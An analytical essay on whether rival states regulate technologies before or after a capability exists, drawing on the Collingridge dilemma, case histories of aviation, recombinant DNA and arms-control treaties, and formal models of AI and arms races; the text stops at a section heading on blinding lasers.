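# When Rival States Regulate a Technology: Before or After the Capability Exists

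## When does a rule count as early or late?

Governments limit technologies through domestic law, which binds people and companies on their own territory, and through agreements with other states, such as arms-control treaties. They can make either kind of rule before anyone has built the technology, or wait until it exists and its effects are visible. The choice is harder under rivalry, where each state counts the other's gain as its own loss, because if one state holds back, its rival may go ahead. The United States and the Soviet Union faced this problem during the Cold War over nuclear weapons, missile defences and germ warfare. Governments face it again today over artificial intelligence (AI).

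### Stages and dates

A technology passes through four stages: idea, capability, deployment, and use or harm. A capability exists once somebody has demonstrated that the technology can do something, even if nobody has put it into service. Deployment begins when an army or a company puts the capability into regular service. Use or harm might mean a weapon fired in war or a plane crash. The stages do not always come in this order, since a laboratory accident can hurt people before anyone has deployed anything.

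A rule has three dates of its own: when a legislature or a group of states adopts it, when the people it covers must start to comply, and when an authority starts checking on them and penalising those who don't, which may be later still. The gaps can be long. Governments adopted the Biological Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans germ weapons, in 1972, but it came into effect only on 26 March 1975. *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences* (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2025) marked the fiftieth anniversary of that date.

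Four stages and three dates allow twelve comparisons, and a rule can be early on one and late on another. Subtracting the stage's date from the rule's date gives a negative number if the rule came first. The most important comparison is between a rule's adoption and the first demonstration of the capability it limits. A rule is anticipatory if a government adopts it before anyone has demonstrated the capability, and reactive if it comes after someone has demonstrated, deployed or used the capability. These terms don't settle the other comparisons. For example, a reactive rule can still come well before deployment, and an anticipatory rule can go unenforced until the harm is done.

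Whether an AI rule counts as early depends on the date it is measured against. David Janků's essay *Why we should regulate AI before development*, published by the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, describes a first wave of policy that concentrated on testing AI models before their release. Such a test is early relative to deployment but late relative to demonstration, because the model already exists inside the laboratory, where a thief can copy it or an employee can release it by mistake. Janků wants governments to decide in advance which systems are too dangerous to build, and only a rule of that kind would be anticipatory.

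### The Collingridge dilemma and the pacing problem

David Collingridge, a British scholar of science and technology, gave the classic account of the drawback of regulating a technology at the idea stage in his book *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, by Genus and Stirling, reproduces his statement of the problem. While a technology is young, people can still change it, but they know too little about its harms to justify doing so. Once the harms are plain, "control has become costly and slow".

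The law review article *Social Control of Technological Risks* explains both halves of the dilemma. A young technology is still changing, and many of its effects appear only after people have built it into products, sold it widely and changed their habits around it. By then, some companies and customers also have an interest in keeping it. The end point of this process is lock-in, after which the technology is too widespread, or too well defended by its owners, for anyone to limit it without unacceptable losses.

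*If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) points out that Collingridge thought his dilemma could be escaped. Genus and Stirling complain that scholars cite the dilemma far more often than they engage with his answers to it. Those answers are mostly ways to keep mistakes correctable. For instance, a society can keep several technical options open, prefer many small installations to a few enormous ones, or choose designs that still perform tolerably if the predictions behind them are wrong.

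One can also object to the first half of the dilemma, since a new technology need not bring a new kind of risk. A new factory process may emit a pollutant that regulators have understood for decades, and *Social Control of Technological Risks* counts most successes of environmental regulation as cases of this sort. It adds that regulators have used redundant safeguards to keep some very complex systems, such as civil aviation, safe without fully understanding them. It lists AI as a difficult case because the name covers so many different activities that a rule aimed at "AI" may easily miss the source of danger.

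If Collingridge was right, regulating late is not always a failure, because a government that waits learns more about the technology. The delay may still do more harm than the knowledge is worth. An essay in Lawfare, an American publication on law and security, argues a strong version of this view, that lawmakers err far more often by acting too soon than by acting too late. But the seriousness of either mistake depends on how hard it is to undo. A premature rule that lawmakers can revise in a year or two is a smaller error than a rule postponed until the technology is locked in, and a general preference for waiting ignores this difference.

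The pacing problem is a different complaint, although people often confuse the two. *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma, Technological Determinism* (2018) defines it as the notion that laws and regulations are increasingly unable to keep up with innovation. The trouble here is speed, because bills stall, agencies take years to write regulations, and courts work through one case at a time while the technology moves on.

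A legislature that could pass any law overnight would still face the Collingridge dilemma, because its members would not know what to prohibit. If they could forecast every harm perfectly but had to pass laws the usual way, the pacing problem would remain, because bills would still have to get through committee. Chlorofluorocarbons, the chemicals once common in refrigerators and spray cans, are mainly a case of missing knowledge. Manufacturers had been selling them for decades before chemists worked out in the 1970s that they destroy ozone in the upper atmosphere. Early aviation is closer to a pure case of slow law, because the danger of crashes was obvious without research.

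Recent writing on AI differs on whether slow regulation is part of Collingridge's dilemma. *The Moral Check* (2026) presents regulators' lag behind AI developers as an example of the dilemma, while *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) treats the slowness of legal institutions as a separate difficulty that makes it worse. The second usage is better here because the two problems need different remedies. Ignorance of a technology's effects calls for more research, while slow institutions, such as a deadlocked parliament, call for faster procedure.

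Measuring legal lag by the date of the first statute that names a technology can make the law look slower than it was, because older and more general law may already apply. *The Value of Waiting*, from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, counts more than 500 federal regulations, standards and other governance documents relevant to AI, in addition to consumer-protection powers and court cases. The count does not show how many of those documents restrain anybody.

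### Lateness without a rival

Both problems arise even within a single country that has no foreign competitor, so it is hard to blame late rules on rivalry. *Social Control of Technological Risks* describes environmental regulation as stuck catching up with products that companies have already sold at scale, and its explanation involves no rival state. If two hostile powers limit a weapon ten years after its first test, their hostility may have caused the delay, but they might have taken ten years anyway.

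Two American cases give some idea of how long "anyway" can be. The dates for civil aviation come from *William P. MacCracken, Jr*, a short history by the Federal Aviation Administration, and Downs's *Calvin Coolidge, Dwight Morrow, and the Air Commerce Act of 1926*. The dates for recombinant DNA, the technique of joining genetic material from different organisms and growing it in bacteria, come mainly from Yi's *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (2025) and Johnson's *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines* (1982), a briefing for the US Congress.

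| | American civil aviation | Recombinant DNA |
|---|---|---|
| Idea | Long before 1903 | By 1969, in a Stanford doctoral proposal |
| Demonstration | December 1903, first powered flight | 1972–73, first joined molecules and cloned genes |
| Deployment | First World War; commercial air mail under a law of 1925 | Commercial products, after 1978 |
| Rule adopted | 20 May 1926, Air Commerce Act | 23 June 1976, guidelines of the National Institutes of Health (NIH) |
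| Rule binding | 1 May 1927, last day to apply for a licence | 1976, for research with NIH money |
| Rule enforced | $500 fine for failing to apply; grace period for applicants ended 1 July 1927 | Through control of federal grants |

The Air Commerce Act came more than 22 years after the Wright brothers' flight, and another 13 months passed before its last grace period ran out. But it came only about a year after the law that opened air mail to private contractors, when the airline business barely existed. Counting from the Wright brothers' flight exaggerates the failure to act, because for much of that time there was little civil flying to regulate.

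Downs attributes the delay to domestic politics. Several aviation bills had failed in Congress before 1925. Aircraft makers distrusted one another and could not agree on what to ask for, defenders of states' rights feared a federal takeover, and congressional committees would not give up their share of jurisdiction over aviation. Yet the industry wanted regulation. According to the FAA, Coolidge signed the Act at the urging of aviation leaders who thought the aeroplane could not reach its commercial potential without federal action.

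Foreign powers did figure somewhat in the debate. While the country debated civil flying, it also argued publicly over whether to create an independent air force. The board that Coolidge appointed in 1925 under the banker Dwight Morrow considered whether the United States was in danger of air attack and concluded that it was not. The board also noted that Europe was ahead in passenger and cargo traffic, which was, if anything, a reason to hurry. The case shows that a government can take two decades over a rule that its own industry requests and no foreign threat obstructs. It is much weaker evidence about limits that would weaken a country against its rivals, since licensing pilots did not weaken the United States in that way.

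Recombinant DNA moved faster. In the summer of 1971 Janet Mertz, a graduate student in Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford, told a course at Cold Spring Harbor that she planned to put genes from a tumour virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Her instructor, Robert Pollack, telephoned Berg to object, and she dropped the experiment. Berg's group had meanwhile been building hybrid molecules, and the historical study *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* dates the start of the wider concern to the work they published in 1972. In 1973 another of Berg's students, John Morrow, worked with Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer to clone animal genes in bacteria. In July 1974 Berg and other leading biologists publicly asked colleagues to suspend two classes of experiment. About 150 scientists met at Asilomar, in California, in February 1975 to sort experiments by risk. The National Institutes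 of Health's *Recombinant DNA Research Guidelines* record that on 23 June 1976 the agency's director issued binding conditions for the work it funded.

By the strict definition, those guidelines were reactive, because they came three or four years after the first demonstrations. But they also came more than two years before Genentech and its collaborators got bacteria to make human insulin in September 1978, which was still a laboratory result and not a medicine on sale. The classification also depends on which capability is meant. Biologists had shown that they could splice genes, but nobody had shown that splicing could produce an epidemic, so the rule was anticipatory with respect to that feared capability.

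The NIH could act quickly on recombinant DNA partly because it funded research and could attach conditions to its grants without waiting for a vote. Congress held extensive hearings in 1977 and considered several bills, but by the time of Johnson's briefing in July 1982 it had passed no law directly regulating the research. A historian who counted only statutes would miss the NIH's conditions and conclude that American law never regulated recombinant DNA research.

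The guidelines also show the drawback of acting on little knowledge. Johnson reports that by 1978 they had proved needlessly restrictive, and the NIH added a procedure for revising them. It loosened the containment rules twice in 1980 and in July 1981 exempted work with the laboratory strain of *E. coli* that about 80 per cent of studies used. The NIH had corrected the early rule within five years, much as Collingridge would have advised. It is harder to say whether the original fear was unreasonable. *Social Control of Technological Risks* allows that the biologists may have assessed the danger well or may simply have been lucky.

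Across the two baselines, the time from demonstration to adoption ranges from about three years to more than twenty. That range is so wide that the length of a delay cannot show whether a rival caused it. Better evidence would be a record from the time of officials citing the rival as their reason, a draft rule they shelved when the rival acted, or a change in timing that follows a change in the rivalry while the technology stays much the same.

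### Companies, states and the reach of a rule

Scientists in the 1970s competed hard, which put pressure on compliance with the NIH guidelines but did not prevent the guidelines from being issued. Genentech was racing groups at Harvard and the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), to clone the gene for insulin. Yi recounts that in early 1977 a UCSF researcher used a piece of carrier DNA that the NIH had not yet certified. After learning of the breach, the laboratory kept working with the resulting clones for a time, but eventually destroyed them. Boyer, by then a founder of Genentech, had chemists build an artificial insulin gene, which the guidelines did not restrict in the same way as natural human DNA.

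Janků describes both companies and nations cutting corners in a race for AI. The two races are similar, but they have different remedies. A government can bind every company on its territory on the same day, so that no company falls behind a domestic competitor by obeying. No authority can bind states this way. A state that limits itself by domestic law has to consider rival loss, which is what it expects to lose to a rival that does not accept the same limit. An agreement between rivals can reduce that loss, but only if each side consents and can check on the other, so an agreement can come late for reasons that a domestic regulator does not face.

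The biologists kept the two kinds of rule apart. At the opening of the Asilomar meeting, David Baltimore, one of the organisers, took the military use of gene splicing off the agenda. In June 1982, the NIH's advisory committee considered adding a ban on using recombinant DNA to develop biological weapons. Johnson reports that its members voted against the ban because they thought the 1972 convention, to which both the United States and the Soviet Union belonged, was already broad enough to cover such work. The ban would have been a condition on American research grants, so it could not have bound a Soviet laboratory anyway.

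## Why might rivalry delay a rule, and when might it hasten one?

A state that restrains itself early loses more when a rival can pull ahead. But a race can also make waiting more harmful, because states build and deploy quickly, and the technology may become locked in before any government has written a rule. A simple calculation for a single government shows how these two effects weigh against each other.

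### One government: act now or wait

Suppose a government is considering a domestic limit on a new technology and does not yet know whether the technology is harmful. Let C be the rule's domestic cost, including the benefits people give up by complying, and let L be the rival loss. Let p be the chance that the technology is harmful, H the harm it would do, and q the chance that lock-in occurs while the government waits to find out.

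A government that acts now pays C + L whether or not the danger was real. A government that waits pays nothing if the technology turns out to be harmless. If the technology turns out to be harmful and lock-in has come, the country suffers H. If lock-in has not come, the government adopts the rule late and pays C + L then. The expected costs are:

- Acting now: C + L
- Waiting: p[qH + (1 − q)(C + L)]

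The table uses invented numbers, with H = 100, p = 0.1 and C = 5.

| | L | q | Cost of acting now | Cost of waiting | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rival | 0 | 0.7 | 5 | 7.15 | Act |
| Rival, same chance of lock-in | 4 | 0.7 | 9 | 7.27 | Wait |
| Rival, higher chance of lock-in | 4 | 0.9 | 9 | 9.09 | Act |

The rival loss adds 4 to the expected loss from acting now but only 0.12 to the expected loss from waiting, because a government that waits incurs it only if the technology is harmful and lock-in has not occurred, which has a 3 per cent chance. The government therefore waits. In the last row, the race also raises the chance of lock-in, which increases the expected loss from waiting enough to make acting now slightly better again.

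Rearranging the two costs shows how much rival loss a government should accept. It should act now if

C + L < pqH / [1 − p(1 − q)]

With q = 0.7 the right-hand side is about 7.22, so any rival loss above 2.22 is a reason to wait. With q = 0.9 it is about 9.09, and the limit rises to 4.09. If the rival loss were 5, the government should wait even in the faster race. The government's estimate of the danger matters as much. In the middle row, it should act if it puts p at 0.13 instead of 0.1.

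Officials can therefore cite the same rival to argue against a rule, by warning that a limit would give the rival the lead (a claim about L), or to argue for one, by warning that the race will soon make the technology impossible to withdraw (a claim about q).

The model assumes that a rule at home prevents the harm, but a dangerous germ that escapes from a rival's laboratory can still infect people in a country that bans work on it. In such cases, acting alone provides less safety, and an agreement with the rival is worth more. The model also leaves out the possibility that a government will learn nothing by waiting, or learn only from a disaster. Finally, it leaves out choices between acting and waiting, such as a narrow rule, or a rule adopted now whose duties begin only when a stated condition is met.

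Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, analyse the value of waiting in more detail, for an economy with one planner and no rival state. The planner can move each sector from an old technology to a new one, which grows faster but may cause a disaster. If the disaster comes, some of the sectors that have adopted the new technology cannot switch back, and the chance of this corresponds to q. Each year without a disaster makes the planner more optimistic. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the planner starts with a 10 per cent belief that a disaster is coming, and expects such a disaster to take ten years on average to arrive. Ten years without one would lower the belief to about 4 per cent.

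The best policy in this economy is to adopt the technology gradually, beginning where it could do the least damage and speeding up only when a disaster has become unlikely. Private companies adopt it too fast because they bear only part of the damage. Acemoglu and Lensman also find that if the potential damage is large, a faster-growing technology should eventually be adopted more slowly. The damage grows with the technology's capabilities, and a short delay sacrifices little of the benefit because so much of it lies in the distant future.

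That last point would be much weaker if a rival could use the delay to take the lead. Acemoglu and Lensman also assume in their model that society learns about the danger at the same speed whether or not anyone uses the technology. They defend this by saying that people can recognise many misuses before adoption is widespread. If Collingridge was right that a technology's harms become plain only after it has spread, delaying adoption also delays learning about those harms.

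### Two states: mutual restraint

The payoffs below, also invented, are for two states that each choose whether to build a technology or hold back. State A's payoff comes first in each cell, and T is the payoff from building while the other state holds back.

| | B holds back | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, T |
| **A builds** | T, 0 | 1, 1 |

If T = 4, the states are in a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by building whatever the other does, because it gets 4 instead of 3 if the other holds back and 1 instead of 0 if the other builds. Both therefore build and get 1, although each would get 3 if both held back. If T = 2, they are in an assurance game. Each prefers to hold back if the other does, but neither wants to hold back alone, so mutual restraint and a race are both stable.

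T is high if being first brings a lasting advantage. It is low if the rival would soon catch up, or if the technology endangers its owner, as a germ weapon might if it infected the attacker's own troops.

Even in an assurance game, the states may fail to agree. With T = 2, a state should hold back only if it thinks the other is more likely than not to do the same. If holding back alone brought −4 instead of 0, perhaps because the rival could then dictate terms, the state would have to be more than 83 per cent sure. Governments can accidentally weaken a rival's confidence that they will hold back. *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race*, a newsletter essay, observes that hedging which seems reasonable to one side can look like aggression to the other. A government that starts a research programme purely as insurance gives its rival a reason to start one too.

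In an assurance game, governments could agree on a rule early with little more than believable statements of intent. In a prisoner's dilemma, they need a way to catch and punish cheating, which can take years to negotiate. Before anyone has demonstrated a capability, nobody knows how much a state would gain by building it alone, so two governments may disagree about which game they are in.

### The inspection trade-off

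Arms are expensive, and two states could usually both gain by keeping the same balance of power with fewer weapons. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that states seldom do this because inspections reveal too much. A state could prove it isn't secretly cheating by letting inspectors go anywhere, but inspectors who search a base for banned missiles also learn how to attack it.

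In Coe and Vaynman's model, one state can arm in secret and another can respond by arming itself or going to war. A deal that depends on inspection is possible only if some level of inspection makes detection likely enough to deter cheating, while revealing so little else that the inspecting state would rather keep the agreement than exploit what it has learned. If inspectors could learn about compliance and nothing more, a deal would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat. An appendix shows that the main results still hold when both states can arm.

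Their evidence from between the world wars fits this well. The naval powers limited large warships, which took years to build in open yards where spies and journalists could see them. They did not limit aircraft or armies. Civilian factories could switch to making bombers, so an agreement on aircraft would have needed inspectors on the ground, and the British Admiralty feared in 1932 that inspectors would discover how far its stocks of war material had run down. Iraq in the 1990s is a more extreme case. The office responsible for hiding Saddam Hussein's weapons programmes also ran his personal security, so a thorough inspection would have helped anyone planning to overthrow him.

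Better-designed inspections can ease the problem. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere" for a treaty on intermediate-range missiles, then decided it could not accept them on its own territory. In the second round of talks, from 1985 to 1987, it proposed inspecting a single production plant, using a sensor that could recognise banned missiles as they left without revealing the design of permitted ones. The Soviet leadership had meanwhile decided that inspections would embarrass its generals more than they would weaken the country, and the two sides signed the treaty.

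Coe and Vaynman note that the rivalries they studied account for almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending over the past two centuries. That makes the cases important but does not show what share of failed negotiations the trade-off explains. The theory also depends on states punishing the cheating they detect. A paper from the National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank, disputes that the United States does this. It claims that Washington is usually reluctant to act on violations and keeps observing agreements long after its opponents have stopped. If so, an American government would still face a rival loss after both sides had signed, and would have more reason to put off signing. The claim is sweeping, and testing it would require examining each treaty.

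The trade-off is different before a capability exists, when inspectors have little to count. A ban on something nobody has built is a limit of zero. Coe and Vaynman argue that a limit of zero nuclear weapons needs closer monitoring than a limit of a hundred, because secret cheating would shift the balance of power further. Inspectors would also have to look for research instead of finished weapons. A small team is easy to disguise in an ordinary laboratory, and one inside a military institute probably works near other secrets.

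Banning a weapon before it exists also has advantages. A cheater has to invent the weapon before building it, which may give the other side years to notice. There is no arsenal to hide, and fewer officers and manufacturers have a stake in the weapon. Coe and Vaynman compare a ban on making fissile material, the uranium or plutonium at the core of a nuclear bomb, with a ban on turning that material into bombs. The first is easier to monitor because reactors and enrichment plants are large, few and slow, while a state could assemble weapons quickly at any of many military bases. By the same reasoning, an anticipatory rule is most likely to work where the only route to the capability runs through something big and visible, such as a special plant or a test explosion, and least likely to work where a few people could finish the job on equipment they might own for other reasons.

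The model is also less reliable at this early stage because it assumes that both states know how quickly secret work would succeed and how much power it would bring. Nobody knows either of these things before the capability has been demonstrated.

### Leaders, followers and parity

Rivals may also disagree about a limit because one of them is ahead. Suppose the leader has 100 missiles and the follower has 40. The leader resists a cap of 100 on each side because it would have to stop while the follower caught up, and the follower resists a freeze because it would be held at 40. If the two sides had equal numbers, a freeze would be the same as a cap at the current level, so this source of disagreement would disappear.

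A leader may welcome a limit that preserves its lead. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (Maurer 2018) describes states that seek agreements for advantage, either by limiting the adversary more strictly or by limiting the kind of weapon the adversary is better at making. Between the wars, for instance, the United States and Britain held Japan to a ratio of 10 to 6 in naval strength. In the act-or-wait model, such a limit has a negative rival loss, which makes acting early more attractive to the leader. It does not help persuade the follower, who has to accept the lower number.

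Rivalry can favour an early deal because neither state yet knows who will win the race. Suppose that the winner will gain 10, the loser will lose 10, and each will spend 3 on trying. A state that rates its chance of winning at one half expects to end up 3 worse off, so it should prefer a ban that leaves both at zero. It should refuse the ban only if it rates its chance above 65 per cent. As research advances and one side pulls ahead, that side has more reason to refuse. If the two sides instead reach parity, that can favour a later deal.

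But ignorance also allows overconfidence. If both governments rate their chances at 70 per cent, both will refuse the ban, although they cannot both be right. The argument for an early deal works only if one side is modest about its chances and the other is not too confident.

Once a gap has opened, the leader may be able to persuade the follower to hold back by offering something in return. Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, model a pact in which the follower gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries. When the rewards of supremacy are high, such a pact can prevent a race only if the gap falls within a certain range. Some followers may hold back without a pact. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, find that a follower that is not very capable, or only moderately hostile, does not use a risky technology unless it catches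 up.

### Races that endanger everyone

Most formal models of technology races are about how careful the racers are, not when governments choose to adopt a rule. They are still relevant to timing because they show at which stage a race is most dangerous and what happens when rivals learn about each other.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between zero and some maximum, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended; otherwise everybody suffers a disaster. Success is worth 1 to the winner and a disaster is worth 0. A rival's success is worth 1 minus e, where e is enmity. At e = 1, a team considers a rival's success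 as bad as a disaster.

Their formulas give the following chances of disaster when the maximum capability is 2.

| | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Two teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Teams take more risks when they are more hostile to one another and, in these examples, when there are more of them. Risk also depends on what teams know. A team that does not know its own capability is fairly careful because it cannot tell whether skipping precautions would help, while a team that knows it is weak takes more risks. When all teams know one another's capabilities, a leader with a rival close behind drops its precautions to stay ahead. This full information can still be safer than each team knowing only its own capability if enmity is low and capability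 matters little. Adding teams can also reduce the danger if capability matters a lot and each team knows only its own, because only weak teams then take large risks, and a weak team is unlikely to win a crowded race.

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models a race between two states in which luck also matters. How much a lead improves a state's odds depends on the race's "decisiveness". A lead of 0.2 gives a 55 per cent chance of winning when decisiveness is 1 and an 88 per cent chance when it is 10. Higher decisiveness usually makes the race more dangerous, because cutting corners on safety then improves a state's odds more. As before, states that know nobody's capabilities, not even their own, are never less safe than states that know only their own.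 Knowing both sides' capabilities is more dangerous than knowing only one's own when decisiveness is high, but safer when it is lower, because a state that can see it is far behind has less reason to cut corners.

Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to be low at first, when nobody knows which line of research will work, and to rise as the goal becomes clearer. They illustrate this with the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists in several countries were still publishing their work on fission. By 1942, the American and British governments were much more confident that a bomb was possible, and secrecy and spending grew. The United States went ahead with the first test even though Edward Teller, one of the project's physicists, still worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere, which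 calculations had shown to be improbable.

Their example of dangerous ignorance is the missile race of the late 1950s. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted about his missile factories, and the US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union could have hundreds of long-range missiles as early as 1959. The United States built quickly to catch up. In 1961 it learned that it had 40 such missiles and the Soviet Union had four. It kept building and had more than 1,000 by 1965, so the mistake cannot explain the whole build-up.

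These cases illustrate the model but do not test it. Nobody has measured decisiveness, and Emery-Xu and colleagues infer it from how confident scientists and officials sounded. If they are right about its direction, early agreements require smaller concessions. While success is uncertain, a state gives up little by being careful, but it also sees little reason to negotiate. When success is close, a limit would prevent more harm, but each side has more to lose by accepting it. Inspection may then add to the danger, because if an agreement collapsed, two close rivals would know exactly how close they are.

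*Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems* (Qi, 2026) looks at timing more directly, though for companies instead of states. It models two AI companies whose products improve with time, where the first to release takes the larger share of the market. One of Qi's examples is Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to drop its promise to pause when safety measures lagged behind capabilities. Its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, said that stopping alone would not help anyone if rival laboratories carried on. Qi concludes that both companies release at the same moment, earlier than is best for society. In the model, a minimum quality standard would solve the problem, but a compulsory waiting period would make it worse, because companies would freeze their models sooner to start the wait.

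The paper is an unreviewed preprint, which Qi labels "preliminary and incomplete", and its main results do not hold up. With Qi's own numbers, each company earns about 0.15 if both release at the predicted moment, but a company that let the other go first and released a better product later would earn about 0.21, so it would wait. The warning about waiting periods also fails. In Qi's formula, the delay reduces both companies' profits by the same proportion whatever their place in the queue, so it gives neither a reason to freeze its model earlier. The older result that Qi builds on still stands, which is that an advantage for whoever is first brings the first release forward. For a government that is still waiting for evidence, an earlier release means a higher q.

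## Which weapons have been restricted before they were deployed?

States have several times agreed to limit a weapon before any army had it in regular service, and some of those limits have lasted for decades. *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (Scharre and Lamberth, 2022) and *Regulation-Tolerant Weapons, Regulation-Resistant Weapons and the Law of War* (Watts, 2015) survey the history of such agreements and are the sources for many of the facts in the table. All sixteen entries are agreements between states. The fourth column is a judgement about rival powers' attitude around the time of signing.

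| Agreement | What it limited | Stage at signing | Did rival powers want the weapon? | Did the limit hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| St Petersburg Declaration, 1868 | Small explosive bullets | Developed, not in wide use | Slightly | Mostly |
| Hague declaration on balloons, 1899 | Bombs dropped from balloons | Crude attempts only | Little; much more by 1907 | No |
| Hague declaration on gas, 1899 | Shells that spread poison gas | Not yet developed | Little; much more by 1915 | No |
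| Hague declaration on bullets, 1899 | Expanding bullets | In British service | Britain did | Mostly |
| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | Battleships and other large warships | In service | Yes | Until 1936 |
| Geneva Protocol, 1925 | Use of gas and germs in war | Gas used in the First World War; few germ weapons | Somewhat; they kept stocks of gas | Mostly, between states able to retaliate |
| Antarctic Treaty, 1959 | Military bases and weapons tests in Antarctica | No weapons stationed there | No | Yes |
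| Outer Space Treaty, 1967 | Nuclear weapons in orbit or on the Moon | Warheads in service, none in orbit | Little | Yes |
| Seabed Treaty, 1971 | Nuclear weapons placed on the seabed | Warheads in service, none on the seabed | Little | Yes |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | Possession of germ weapons | Developed and stockpiled | The Soviet Union did, secretly | No; the Soviet Union broke it |
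| Environmental Modification Convention, 1977 | Altering the environment as a weapon | Rain-making used in Vietnam; larger methods untried | Little | Yes |
| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, 1987 | American and Soviet land-based missiles of middle range | In service | Yes | Until 2019 |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, 1993 | Possession and use of chemical weapons | In service and used | Less than before | Mostly |
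| Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons, 1995 | Lasers designed to blind permanently | Prototypes | Slightly | Yes |
| Landmine treaty, 1997 | Anti-personnel mines | In wide service | Yes; the United States, Russia and China stayed out | Only among members; five European states left in 2025–26 |
| Cluster munitions treaty, 2008 | Bombs and shells that scatter smaller ones | In wide service | Yes; the same three stayed out | Only among members; Lithuania left in 2025 |

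Seven of these limits came before the weapon was in regular or wide service: those covering explosive bullets, balloons, gas shells, Antarctica, orbit, the seabed and blinding lasers. Five of the seven held, at least mostly. Of the nine that came later, only four did: those on expanding bullets, environmental modification and the use of gas, and the Chemical Weapons Convention. On a simple count, early limits have held more often.

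Some of these verdicts are disputable. Armies now use tracer rounds and small exploding projectiles that the wording of the 1868 ban prohibits, but they have not commonly used bullets meant to explode inside a person, which the ban was intended to prevent. Lena Trabucco, a researcher at the University of Copenhagen, cites expanding bullets as an example of how fragile such law can be when enforcement is weak. The landmine and cluster munition treaties have restrained many countries, but they count here as failures between rivals because the most powerful countries never joined.

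### Balloons and gas

Delegates to the 1899 peace conference at The Hague agreed to a five-year ban on dropping projectiles and explosives from balloons. Austrian forces had floated bombs towards Venice in 1849 with little effect, and balloons were still so hard to aim that delegates feared for undefended cities. They limited the ban to five years because they expected someone to build a steerable, more accurate balloon soon. Britain refused to ratify the declaration. Lord Wolseley, the head of its army, wanted to explore bombing from balloons because better weapons could make up for a shortage of men.

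By the second Hague conference, in 1907, the ban had lapsed and flying machines had improved. Britain now wanted to renew the ban because it feared that air power would threaten its naval supremacy. France, Germany and Italy, which had made progress in aeronautics, opposed renewal. The conference still adopted a new declaration, but Watts notes that France, Germany, Japan and Russia, which had all been parties to the first one, did not ratify it. These reversals fit the idea that rivals can agree more easily before they know who is likely to win the race.

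An Italian pilot dropped bombs from an aeroplane in Libya in November 1911, and in August 1914 a German airship bombed the Belgian city of Liège, killing nine civilians. Germany did not break the Hague balloon ban, because the first declaration had expired and Germany had declined to ratify the second. Scharre and Lamberth nonetheless describe Germany as launching such attacks despite the Hague prohibitions. A separate 1907 rule against bombarding undefended towns did apply, but by the end of the war all the main belligerents had bombed enemy cities.

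An expiry date makes a rule easier to correct, which Collingridge considered important. But in this case it also let governments reconsider just as some of them began to see what they would be giving up. A permanent ban might have done no better, since the 1899 declaration on gas had no expiry date and also failed.

The 1899 Hague Declaration on asphyxiating gases is the clearest anticipatory rule in the table, because nobody had yet developed the gas shells it prohibited. The American delegate, Alfred Mahan, objected that nobody could show such a weapon was inhumane before it existed. Germany fired 3,000 shells filled with a chemical irritant at British troops in October 1914 and 18,000 tear-gas shells at the Russians in January 1915, but neither attack worked. In April 1915, at Ypres in Belgium, German soldiers opened 5,730 canisters by hand and released 170 tons of chlorine. When France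 and Britain protested, Germany replied that the declaration covered only projectiles.

Fear of a rival helped end the gas ban. The French army had tried tear-gas grenades in August 1914, and American newspapers carried false reports of a French shell that released poison gas. Scharre and Lamberth suggest that these reports may have spurred Germany to develop its own gas to avoid losing the race for a weapon that might end the war.

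The Geneva Protocol of 1925, which banned the use of gas after armies had fired it in 66 million shells, held better than the earlier, anticipatory ban. All the major powers entered the Second World War with chemical weapons, but they hardly used them on the battlefield against enemies who could retaliate with them. Scharre and Lamberth attribute the difference mainly to what governments had learned about gas. In 1915 it seemed a possible way out of the stalemate in the trenches. By 1939 governments knew that it killed few troops who had protective gear and that the enemy would retaliate. But both sides also had large stocks of gas in 1939, which made the threat of retaliation stronger than it had been in early 1915.

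The wording of the two rules may also have mattered. *Convergent Flexibility* (Canfil, 2026) distinguishes general rules, which cover a wide category, from vague ones, whose boundaries are unclear. Canfil had 450 legal professionals write opinions on whether a treaty covered a hypothetical new technology. He randomly varied the treaty's precision, the technology's novelty, and whether the client was a government that wanted permission to use it. General wording led the lawyers towards the same, more restrictive reading, partly because they wanted to keep their clients from appearing to violate the treaty.

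The Geneva Protocol is only about 350 words, and lawyers extended it to new chemical weapons for five decades without amending it. The Chemical Weapons Convention has more than 200 pages, yet its members had to amend it to cover novichok, a family of nerve agents developed in Russia. By this reasoning, the drafters of an early rule should prohibit a broad kind of harm rather than the device they expect to cause it. The delegates of 1899 instead specified projectiles.

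### Blinding lasers

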